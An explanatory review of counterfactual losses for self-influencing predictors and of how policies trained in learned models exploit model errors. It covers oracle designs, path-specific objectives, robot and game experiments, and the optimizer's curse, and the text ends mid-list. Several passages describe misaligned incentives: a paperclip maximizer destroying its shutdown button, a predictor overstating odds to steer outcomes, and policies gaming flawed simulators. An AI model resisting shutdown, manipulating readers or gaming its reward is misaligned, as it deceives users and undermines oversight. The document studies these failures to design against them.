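# When a predictor trained on a counterfactual loss exploits errors in its learned causal model

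## What is a counterfactual loss, and why compute it in a learned model?

A counterfactual loss is a way of scoring predictions that can change the events they are about. It compares a prediction with the outcome that would have occurred had the prediction had no influence, and disregards whatever people did after reading it. Once people have read the prediction, nobody can observe that other outcome. Several proposals therefore compute it in a causal model, meaning a learned model of which variables affect which, and how strongly. Learned models contain errors. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns behaviour from rewards, researchers have watched systems settle on behaviour that scores well in a learned model only because the model is wrong. Whether a predictor with a counterfactual loss would do the same is less clear, and no experiment seems to have tested it directly. (A predictor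 is any system trained to state probabilities or values for outcomes. What it states is its answer.)

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the underlying problem its current name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Suppose a bank estimates that a loan applicant will probably default, so it charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also affect traffic, and a crime forecast can bring police to a district and deter the crime. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Economists were arguing about this long before machine learning. As Heitzig recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used a fixed-point theorem in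 1954 to show that a prediction can remain correct after it is made public.

A predictor trained only on historical records cannot influence the outcomes in them. A problem arises when it is trained on outcomes that occurred after people read its answers, because its answers may have influenced them. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that forecasts stock prices and learns from the prices that follow. If traders trust it enough, a forecast of zero can bankrupt the company, and the system is then scored as perfectly accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the possibility that even a predictor trained only on historical data may continue to minimize its error after deployment, when its answers do affect outcomes.

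### One coin, three answers

Suppose a coin's chance of heads depends on whether anyone reads the forecast. The probability of heads is 0.6 if nobody reads it and 0.6 + 0.2q if people do, where q is the predictor's stated probability of heads. The loss is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where the first term is due to the coin's unpredictability and the second is the penalty for misstating its chances.

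Without influence, p is 0.6 whatever the predictor answers, so the best answer is 0.60. With influence, p = 0.6 + 0.2q, and the best answer could mean either of two things. It could mean the answer that is still true after people have read it, which requires q = 0.6 + 0.2q and gives q = 0.75. It could also mean the answer with the lowest expected loss, taking into account its effect on the coin's probability. Substituting for p in the formula gives an expected loss of 0.6 − q + 0.6q², which is lowest at q = 5/6, or about 0.833.

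| Answer | Chance of heads once people read it | Expected loss if read | Expected loss if unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.216 | 0.240 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.2625 |
| 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 | 0.294 |

The answer 0.833 is false according to the predictor's own model, because the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time when the predictor gives that answer. It still has a lower loss than the true answer, 0.75. Overstating the chance of heads makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The greater predictability lowers the loss by about 0.0086, while the misstatement raises it by about 0.0044. The difference is small in this example, but a training process that minimizes the loss will find it, and this process rewards influence itself.

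This coin is a variant of one in Perdomo and colleagues' paper. When both parameters equal 0.2, their formulas give 0.75, which they call performatively stable, and 0.833, which they call performatively optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a stable predictor is one whose optimality cannot be refuted from the data it induces. Plain retraining leads to the stable value. If the predictor publishes 0.60, the coin lands heads 72% of the time. Publishing 0.72 raises that to 74.4%, and the next round gives 74.9%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the world does not react too sharply to changes in the predictor. It can fail to converge when any of these conditions is missing.

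The counterfactual answer of 0.60 is useful even though 0.75 is true, because not every question has a single self-consistent answer as the coin does. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, with investors reading the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, and announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 come true. Announcing 0.8 also works, but that equilibrium is unstable. A predictor that must state a self-consistent number has to pick one of the three, and its choice affects the startup's chance of success. The counterfactual question avoids this problem because its answer doesn't depend on which prediction is announced.

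Heitzig nonetheless rejects the counterfactual question, and proposes instead to report a set of values determined by a rule that leaves nothing to choose. Heitzig objects that somebody who has read the answer is not living in a world where nobody read it, so the answer "describes the wrong world". This is hard to dispute as a point about accuracy, since a reader who takes 0.60 at face value is off by twelve percentage points. How much the error matters depends on the use. Somebody who asks about coming dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning, and would be glad if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

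### Cutting a path out of a causal graph

Computing a counterfactual loss requires a precise definition of "no influence", which causal graphs supply. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain that an outside intervention on one variable affects the variables downstream of it but none upstream. In the coin's graph, arrows run from the answer to the readers' reaction, from the reaction to the coin, and from the coin to the loss. Another arrow runs directly from the answer to the loss, because the loss compares the answer with the toss.

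An ordinary intervention on the answer affects the loss both directly and through the readers' reaction. A counterfactual loss keeps only the direct effect, so the computation uses two answers. The readers react to a default, which is either a fixed answer or silence, while the loss is calculated from the answer the predictor actually gave. With silence as the default, the result is a nested counterfactual, the loss under answer q if the readers behaved as they would have under silence. Removing a path of influence this way is called the cut. For the coin, it leaves an expected loss of 0.24 + (0.6 − q)². The 0.24 does not depend on q, so the loss is lowest at q = 0.60.

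The idea goes back at least to a 2016 forum post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, in which Taylor credits it to Chris Olah. Taylor wanted an AI system to choose an action for its effect on some outcome while ignoring any effect through a particular channel. The formula draws two actions, A, which determines the channel, and A′, which determines everything else. The system selects A′ for the highest utility.

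The post's example has a shutdown button and four possible actions:

1. shut down at once;
2. press the button, then shut down;
3. make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button;
4. destroy the button and make 9 paperclips.

If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and shutting down, and 0 for the other two actions. An ordinary maximizer destroys the button and gets 9. Taylor's rule takes the state of the button as given. When the button is intact and unpressed, making 10 paperclips is better than making 9, so the agent never gains by destroying it. Taylor finds that the only solution mixes the first and third actions. The payoffs imply that each has probability one half, because the two actions do equally well only then.

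Taylor's rule draws A from the system's own distribution of actions, so the default is whatever the system would usually do. In the coin example, readers react to the predictor's usual answer, and the best reply to a usual answer of q is 0.6 + 0.2q. The only self-consistent answer, meaning one that is the best reply to itself, is 0.75. The rule therefore removes the gain from steering, and with it the answer 0.833, but it gives the self-consistent answer rather than the answer for a world without influence. Where several self-consistent answers exist, the founder's problem returns.

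Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, fix the default action in advance. They are concerned with agents such as content recommenders, which can get more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. They divide the state of the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part, which consists of the variables that no system should use as a means to an end. Their path-specific objective, U(π, Z_ā, a), is the utility of taking the candidate action a and following policy π afterwards, with the delicate variables Z set to the values they would have had under the default action ā. For a predictor, the action is its answer, Z is the readers' reaction, and the utility is minus the loss.

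In the technical sense used here, a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the graph contains a directed path from its action through that variable to its utility. The cut deletes the arrows from the action into the protected variables, so no such path remains and the system has no incentive to control them. Its action can still influence them, as when publishing an answer of 0.60 pushes the coin to 0.72. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that such side effects can persist, as they did in their simulations.

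The designers still have to work out what the protected variables would have been, and the paper gives three methods. With a policy baseline, they choose a default policy they trust and simulate how the protected variables evolve under it. For the coin, they would simulate readers who hear nothing. This method is the most principled but also the most demanding, because it requires simulating the whole system. A state baseline replaces the policy with a rule for how the protected variables tend to change by themselves, for instance that betting drifts as it did last month. The crudest method is to freeze the variables at their present values, which works if the designers can record those values and expect little change. In all three methods, the values must not depend on the candidate action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

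The choice of default also affects the predictor's best answer. If the default is silence, the coin's readers respond to that, and the best answer is 0.60. If the default is a published forecast of 0.5, they respond to the forecast, and the best answer is 0.70. Both answers are "without influence" in the sense that the predictor cannot steer the result, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either one.

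### Leaving answers unread, or computing the unread case

One can obtain the loss without a causal model by occasionally making the counterfactual happen. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) does this with a counterfactual oracle ("oracle" in this literature usually means an AI system that only answers questions). A random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the unread answer against the outcome. If people do read the answer, the reward is zero. The reward is R = I·S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays unread and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule whose expected value is highest when o equals the expectation of F. The predictor does best by stating the expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer, which is 0.60 for the coin.

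Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the arrangement as two modes. In one, people read the answer, so it can influence the world, but no reward depends on the result. In the other, a reward is at stake but nobody reads the answer. The predictor therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world through its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment. A neural network with one hidden layer learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an answer stayed unread, the company earned a fixed amount. If investors read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread answers fell to zero. On published answers it did not, and by design it could not: a company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and goes on to earn 7.8. (The forecast that would have come true is 10.5.)

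Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as supervised learning on a random subset of questions, with labels that the predictor did not influence. The random selection matters because, if the predictor cannot tell in advance which answers will stay unread, the questions it trains on look just like the questions people rely on, and good behaviour on the training questions carries over to the others.

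The alternative is to hide the answer only inside a model. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, noted that an oracle with a causal model doesn't need a signal that its answer went unread, because it can assume this within the model. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, develops this idea with two diagrams, a learning world and a planning world. The learning world is the real one, where people read answers and the system records what follows. From that record, the system learns a function that predicts how the world changes. The planning world uses this function but deliberately makes one false assumption, that people always see a blank screen. The system searches for the answer that scores best in the planning world, then displays it in the real one. People therefore read every real answer, and the system only computes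 the case where the answer goes unread. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline has the same structure.

Real unread answers give the correct loss without any modelling, so the only reason to use a model is that unread answers are hard to obtain. If one answer in a hundred stays unread, the oracle learns only from that one, and raising the share means withholding more answers from the people who asked for them. The outcome must also be measurable without anybody having acted on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which trains the oracle only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. For questions about rare events or distant years, collecting enough unread cases might take decades.

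Sometimes the unread case can't be observed at all. If users respond to a missing answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle is trained on what happens when people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, but their rule applies only within one team. A commenter under Wei Dai's post points out that separate groups, each running its own oracle and hiding answers at different times, would train their oracles on outcomes influenced by one another's answers.

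Hiding an answer also cuts every causal path from it, including any that designers may want to keep. Suppose a forecast of a bank's trouble reaches both the bank's depositors and its regulator. The designers want to exclude the effect of a run on the bank but keep the effect of better supervision. If both groups learn of the forecast from the same newspaper report, the calculation must treat that report as existing for the regulator but not for the depositors, which no real experiment can arrange. Farquhar and colleagues face the same problem when an agent acts over more than one time step. The effects they want to compute then cannot be identified from experiments, but they can be identified in a simulation, where one can add the assumptions that the data cannot supply.

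### What the model has to get right

In Holtman's design, the learned function must predict what happens when people see a blank screen, but the record has no naturally occurring examples because the real system always displays something. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's random hiding as one solution, a kind of exploration. Another is to use past cases in which people received an answer that was about a different question and gave no information about the present one. This is sensible where such cases exist, but it assumes that an irrelevant answer has the same effect as no answer.

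A similar gap arises in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), which proposes asking a non-agentic AI system for probabilities on the assumption that its output has no influence on reality. If the training data completely contradict that assumption, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number could count as a valid answer.

The coin shows how large the error can get. Suppose every past answer was between 0.70 and 0.80, and people read all of them. The true chance of heads then ranges only from 0.74 to 0.76. A model that puts the strength of influence at 0.1 instead of 0.2, but matches the truth at an answer of 0.75, is off by at most half a percentage point in this range, which is too small to detect from a modest record of tosses. But if nobody reads the answer, which for this coin has the same effect as an answer of zero, the model gives a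 0.675 chance of heads, while the true chance is 0.60. Even a model with the correct slope could be wrong about real readers, who may well respond differently to an announced zero than to no announcement.

Farquhar and colleagues list further requirements. Someone has to choose the variables and draw the arrows between them, and it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables. The protected variables must be at least partly observable, which is hard when they are beliefs. Someone must decide which variables deserve protection, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as an ethical question. If a cut spares some paths, the model must also divide the total influence correctly among all the paths, because the cut removes only the influence that the model assigns to the targeted paths.

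A mistaken theory of the readers does no harm when the loss is computed on real unread answers, because the label comes from the coin. But a loss computed in a model takes its label from the model. If the model puts the chance of heads at 0.675 when the answer is unread, then answering 0.675 minimizes the computed loss, at about 0.219. With a correct model, the computed loss could never fall below 0.24.

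## What happens when policies are trained inside a learned model?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. Model-based reinforcement learning does much of that training inside a learned model of the environment. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run some policy in the real environment, and record each situation, each action and the situation that follows.
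2. Fit a model that predicts the next situation from the current situation and action.
3. Run the policy inside the model, feeding each prediction back in as the next situation, and adjust the policy to raise its total reward, called the return. One such simulated sequence is an imagined rollout.
4. Deploy the policy in the real environment.

Practising in simulation is faster than practising on real robots, and it doesn't break them. But step 3 rewards any behaviour that gets a high return in the model. A policy can get a high return by behaving well or by reaching situations where the model overestimates the return. Researchers call the latter model exploitation. A predictor with a counterfactual loss computed in a causal model goes through much the same steps, with its answer in place of the action and its loss in place of the reward.

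### Fireballs that go out by themselves

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described an early case in *World Models*. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

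The training data came from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then trained the controller, a linear function with only 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the game these networks simulated, favouring parameters that kept the player alive longer.

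In Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved so that it vanished. This does not work in the real game. The model had learned only approximate rules and could not track even the number of monsters. The controller also received the model's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

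They added randomness to the simulated game to make such tricks harder. The model outputs a probability distribution over what happens next, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
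| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survives almost the full minute in the model and less than six seconds in the real game. Random play survives slightly longer in the real game, averaging 210 steps.

Those two rows are weaker evidence of exploitation than they look. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does, so almost any policy gets a near-perfect score and the controller has nothing to learn from. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because their disappearance depended on how the controller moved.

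At a temperature of 1.15, the gap reverses and the simulated game is harder than the real one. The controller's real score beats the best entry on the public leaderboard, which scored 820. At 1.30, the simulation is too hard for the controller to learn much from it. Ha and Schmidhuber could tune the temperature because they could test each controller in the real game. Someone who computes a counterfactual loss in a model has no such test unless some answers actually go unread.

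### Keeping rollouts short

Kurutach and colleagues reported in 2018 that policies tended to exploit regions where the model had little data, and they trained on several models at once to counter this. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner and colleagues (2019) limited how far ahead they simulated the policy. Model exploitation was a well-known problem by 2020, when Ibarz, Tan and colleagues reviewed robot learning in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as optimization finding the parts of the state space where an imperfect model is "erroneously optimistic".

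Short rollouts became a standard way to limit how much the model's errors build up. The model starts from a recorded real situation, runs for a few steps, and then restarts from another recorded situation, rather than simulating a whole episode from its start. Ibarz and colleagues note that after a robot touches an object, the predicted and real paths can diverge quickly even if the model's error at each step is small.

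Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express the problem as the inequality η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C, where η(π) is the policy's return in reality, η̂(π) is its return in the model, and C is the most by which η̂(π) can exceed η(π). C depends on the length of the rollout and on the model's worst error in the region where the policy uses it. Because an error at one step affects every later step, C grows roughly with the square of the rollout's length if the error per step is constant and later rewards are not discounted.

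A policy trained on short rollouts can make short-sighted decisions, because each rollout covers only a few steps. Training therefore usually relies on a value function, a learned estimate of the rewards after the rollout ends, but that estimate can also be wrong.

Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore allow long rollouts but stop them when the model's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold, or when small uncertainties add up to too much. A group used this method to train the Mini Wheelbot, a unicycle robot that is hard to keep upright, to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, it substantially outperformed a conventional controller. The group also refitted the model after each round of driving, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of the new data.

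### Robots that succeed only on video

In more recent work, the learned model is often a video generator. The policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the video generator takes the robot's planned movements and produces the frames that should follow. Another network classifies whether those frames show the robot completing the task, and its output is the reward.

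The concern is a hallucinated success, in which the generated video shows the gripper picking up an object, but the real robot misses when it makes the same movements. Training on the video still rewards those movements.

Jiang and colleagues use three countermeasures. They keep the first frame as a fixed reference so that the generated scene drifts less. They start some rollouts near the point where the robot typically fails, so the model has less video to generate. Partway through training, they also collect new data with the improved policy and refit the model.

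Most of the WoVR tests use LIBERO, a benchmark in which a physics simulator stands in for the real world. The starting policy was trained on one demonstration per task and succeeded 40.5% of the time. Every method then got 2,500 trajectories per group of tasks from the simulator. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these trajectories raised the success rate to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these countermeasures, reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. Even WMPO beat direct training on the same amount of data, so a flawed model can still be worth using.

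WMPO uses a different video generator, so comparing it with WoVR is an imperfect test of the countermeasures. Jiang and colleagues also tested their own method with parts removed, on two of the four groups of tasks. On those tasks, the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time, and the policy trained with the full method succeeded 82.5% of the time. The success rate was 79.7% without the restarts near the point of failure, and 77.5% without refitting but with the same total amount of data. Removing either countermeasure left most of the improvement intact. In these experiments, exploitation appears to have reduced the benefit of training in the model but not eliminated it.

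In their training curves from before the refit, the success rate in the video model could keep rising while the rate in the simulator lagged behind. After the refit, the two rates matched more closely.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a detector to a version of WoVR without the refitting. The detector gives each eight-frame clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and training multiplies the reward by 1 − αH. With α at 0.3, a clip that scores 0.5 loses 15% of its reward.

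| Test | Starting policy | Trained in a model, comparison method | With the new countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, LIBERO | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, LIBERO | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, G1 robot | 67.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

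The comparison method is WMPO in Jiang and colleagues' rows and WoVR in Chen and colleagues' rows. The two LIBERO averages cover different sets of tasks.

The detector's gains on LIBERO are small on average and uneven across tasks. It added 8.0 points on the Spatial tasks and 2.6 on the Object tasks, but lowered the Goal result by 2.4. Raising α to 1 would have lifted the Goal result to 66.2%, above the 64.0% without a detector. Chen and colleagues say in one place that they chose α separately for each group of tasks and in another that they fixed it at 0.3, but the Goal figure in their main results matches the fixed setting. On the real G1 robot, each method had 40 attempts, so 80.0% against 72.5% means 32 successes against 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

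They also checked the detector against human judgement on 50 clips, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. The detector scores a hallucinated clip higher than a non-hallucinated one about 94% of the time. A measure that treats poor image quality as a sign of hallucination does so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a convincing picture is no evidence that the model has predicted the right events.

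Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to longer tasks in *WoVR+*. They compared several video models over the first 200 frames of a rollout, and every model's predictions got worse with time. Long tasks also produce few samples of the late stages. If a policy completes each stage 60% of the time, only about one rollout in five reaches the fourth stage. They therefore start rollouts from recorded situations at the beginning of each stage, and reward completion of that stage alone. On a four-stage task of packaging a phone, success rose from 30% to 75%. Part of that gain would probably have appeared even with a perfect model, because the policy got more practice on the late stages.

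### Repairing the model by hand

Another response is to correct the model's errors directly. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) starts from the observation that people can easily spot gross errors in simulated physics, even when they couldn't demonstrate the right behaviour themselves. In its example, the model lets an agent pass through the walls of a maze. Somebody who compares two runs for success may prefer the one that goes through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner, but will reject it when comparing them for realism.

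One method collects judgements about which of two simulated transitions is more realistic, then adjusts the model to make that transition more probable. It selects transitions that the model is uncertain about, because errors are most likely there. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 judgements raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of judgements on randomly chosen transitions.

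These results come from small, simple environments, and a program that knew the true rules, rather than people, supplied the judgements. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but did not train policies in the repaired model to see whether they still exploited it. They might, because a single remaining error, such as a hole in a wall, may be all a policy needs.

It is also unclear how well the method would carry over to a predictor's causal model. Anybody can see that a wall is solid, but few people could say whether simulated investors react realistically to a forecast that nobody published.

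### Where the gap stays small

Some studies find little or no exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a system that plans with a learned model. At each step, the system uses the model to improve a few candidate action sequences, carries out only the first action of the best one, and then plans again. Its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on Acrobot Swingup, where a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. The comparison covered three training runs with ten test episodes each.

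Spieler and Behnke suggest that this is because the system plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which lets it correct for the model's errors. The planner also searches little, evaluating the model 75 times per step, compared with 120,000 for two older planners. However, the policy that proposes its candidates was itself trained on imagined rollouts.

Results from one task are limited grounds for optimism, and the same paper reports problems on a harder task, Dog Run, in which a simulated dog with many joints has to run. TD-MPC2, one of the methods that Spieler and Behnke build on, overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end. In a related system, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns.

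A larger success is Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems that use imagined trajectories for planning and control. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of human play, practising only inside its own model. Getting a diamond requires a long series of steps in the right order, so whatever errors the model contained did not stop the agent from learning something that worked. However, this result doesn't show how far the model overestimated the agent's chances of success.

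### What separates mild cases from bad ones

Rollout length is the best-supported difference. On LIBERO's longest tasks, WMPO left success unchanged at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. Spieler and Behnke also found that planning further ahead sometimes made performance worse. A forecast that affects its outcome through a single reaction, as in the previous section's coin example, resembles a short rollout. A forecast whose effects pass from investors to lenders to regulators over several months is closer to a long one.

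The range of the data also matters. Ibarz and colleagues found that optimizing inside a model worked well when the data covered an especially broad range of situations and actions. A record whose past answers all lie between 0.70 and 0.80 is very narrow by that standard.

There is less evidence on the effect of optimization strength. When Chen and colleagues trained without their detector on the Object tasks, success was 50.4% after 80 training steps, 54.2% after 120, and 49.6% after 200. One would expect this pattern if further training had begun to exploit the model, but on the other two groups of tasks success kept rising throughout.

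Fresh data helps most when it comes from the improved policy. Jiang and colleagues first fitted their model to 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy. Adding 1,000 more from that policy raised success by 1.7 points, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it by 6.7. Trajectories from the improved policy record real outcomes in the situations where that policy has come to depend on the model's predictions.

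Deploying a predictor doesn't correct its model in the same way. Publishing more answers produces more records of what happens when people read them, but the counterfactual loss depends on what happens when nobody does. With the previous section's mistaken model of the coin, the predictor publishes 0.675 instead of 0.60. The model then predicts heads 74.25% of the time, while the true rate is 73.5%. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 14,000 tosses.

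## Why does optimization find the model's errors?

Optimization can find a model's errors without any information about where they are. It selects the option with the best estimate, and that estimate is more likely to be too favorable as the search covers more options and moves further from the data the model learned from.

### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose a model estimates the value of ten options that are in fact equally good, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates exceeds the true value by about 0.08 on average. With 1,000 options, the highest exceeds it by about 0.16. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and was written for analysts who rank projects by estimated value and then find that the chosen project disappoints.

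*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. For example, suppose two options each have a true value of zero, and each independently gets an estimate of +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +0.05 three times out of four, so it averages 0.025 instead of zero.

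When errors are normally distributed, the bias grows slowly, and searching a hundred times as many options only doubles it. A learned model's errors may not be normally distributed. If most are tiny but a few are huge, a wider search is more likely to include one of the huge ones.

The bias shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, varying the gap between their true values. The original simulation understated the disappointment, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the results. At a gap of 1 standard deviation of the error, for example, the corrected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original.

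| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An option can fall short of its estimate without being a bad choice. If all the options are equally good, the analyst loses nothing by picking an overrated one. The analyst can lose when the model estimates some options much more accurately than others. Suppose one option is worth 0.10 and the model estimates it exactly, while 100 other options are worth nothing and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. About nine times in ten, at least one of the worthless options looks better than the good one.

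Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisy estimates more strongly. In this example, it would bring the hundred noisy estimates close to zero and leave the exact one unchanged. It works only if we know how noisy each estimate is.

### Leaving the data behind

Learned models tend to be least accurate where they had little data, and optimization tends to move toward those regions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their review *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning from fixed records as answering counterfactual questions. To improve on the recorded behaviour, a policy has to do something the record doesn't contain. The model therefore has to make predictions on inputs distributed differently from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Part of the shift comes from the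 new situations the policy reaches, and part from the maximization itself, which favours actions with inflated estimates.

Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε in situations like those in its training data. Over H steps, the best possible upper bound on its number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead the policy into unfamiliar situations, where it keeps making mistakes. If the training data also cover the situations that the policy itself reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively, ignoring a constant factor.

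Optimization can find a model's errors even when the data contain no random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case with unlimited, noise-free data from randomly chosen treatments. The treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. Its true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin gets a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.003. The fitted line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 but the true benefit is 0. Refitting on fresh data doesn't help because it produces the same line.

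In their other example, the model could represent the truth exactly, but the analyst has regularized it by penalizing large coefficients to avoid fitting noise. Refugees live in city A or city B, and their employment outcome is b times a personal trait x in either city. Nearly all the recorded refugees live in B, so the data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, and the penalty splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. For city A, the model therefore predicts half the true effect of the trait, so people with a negative x appear to do better there. A policy that sends them to A has an estimated average gain of about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. The model still predicts the historical outcomes well, and models fitted to other samples have the same error.

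The coin's narrow record leaves a similar ambiguity, between the coin's own bias and the influence of its readers.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise expected employment, yet the standard method, which evaluates an assignment with a fitted model, estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22–75%. Those gains could still be real. After seeing the critique, one of the groups behind the studies estimated the gains without relying on a model of the outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues accept that those estimates establish real gains. The practice they criticize is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that fitted a model and then optimized a decision with it, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the result, and 35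 of those used the same model for both steps.

### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

These are examples of overrated choices. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks a more general question, which is whether a wrong model can ever be safe to optimize in. The paper concerns transition models, which give the probability of each next situation after a given action in a given situation. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under one transition model, and J′(π) its expected return under another. The two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a task, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

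J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

In practice, one of the two is the real world, where π has the higher return, and the other is the learned model, where π′ does. The definition depends only on the order of the policies, so a model that overestimates every return by the same amount is safe by this definition. It also doesn't require any policy to have settled on an error.

In the coin example, the mistaken model from earlier gives the chance of heads for an unread answer as 0.675 instead of 0.60. Of two answers, the one closer to the chance of heads has the lower expected squared error, so the model misranks two answers exactly when their midpoint lies between 0.60 and 0.675. For example, it ranks 0.68 above 0.60, although 0.60 is the correct answer.

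The general argument is easiest to make for policies that can flip a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose the best and worst policies are the same in the model as in reality, and some other policy lies 60% of the way from worst to best in reality but 70% of the way in the model. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability 0.65 and the worst one otherwise lies 65% of the way in both, so it is better than the other policy in reality but worse in the model. Such a pair exists unless the model places every policy at exactly the right point on the scale, in which case it ranks all of them correctly.

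Most reinforcement learning uses stationary policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities in each situation and can't commit to a plan in this way. For these the paper uses gradients. The gradient of the return is the direction in which small changes to the policy's probabilities raise the return fastest. At any policy, the real gradient and the model's gradient can be related in three ways:

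- If they point in different directions, but not opposite ones, some change to the policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality.
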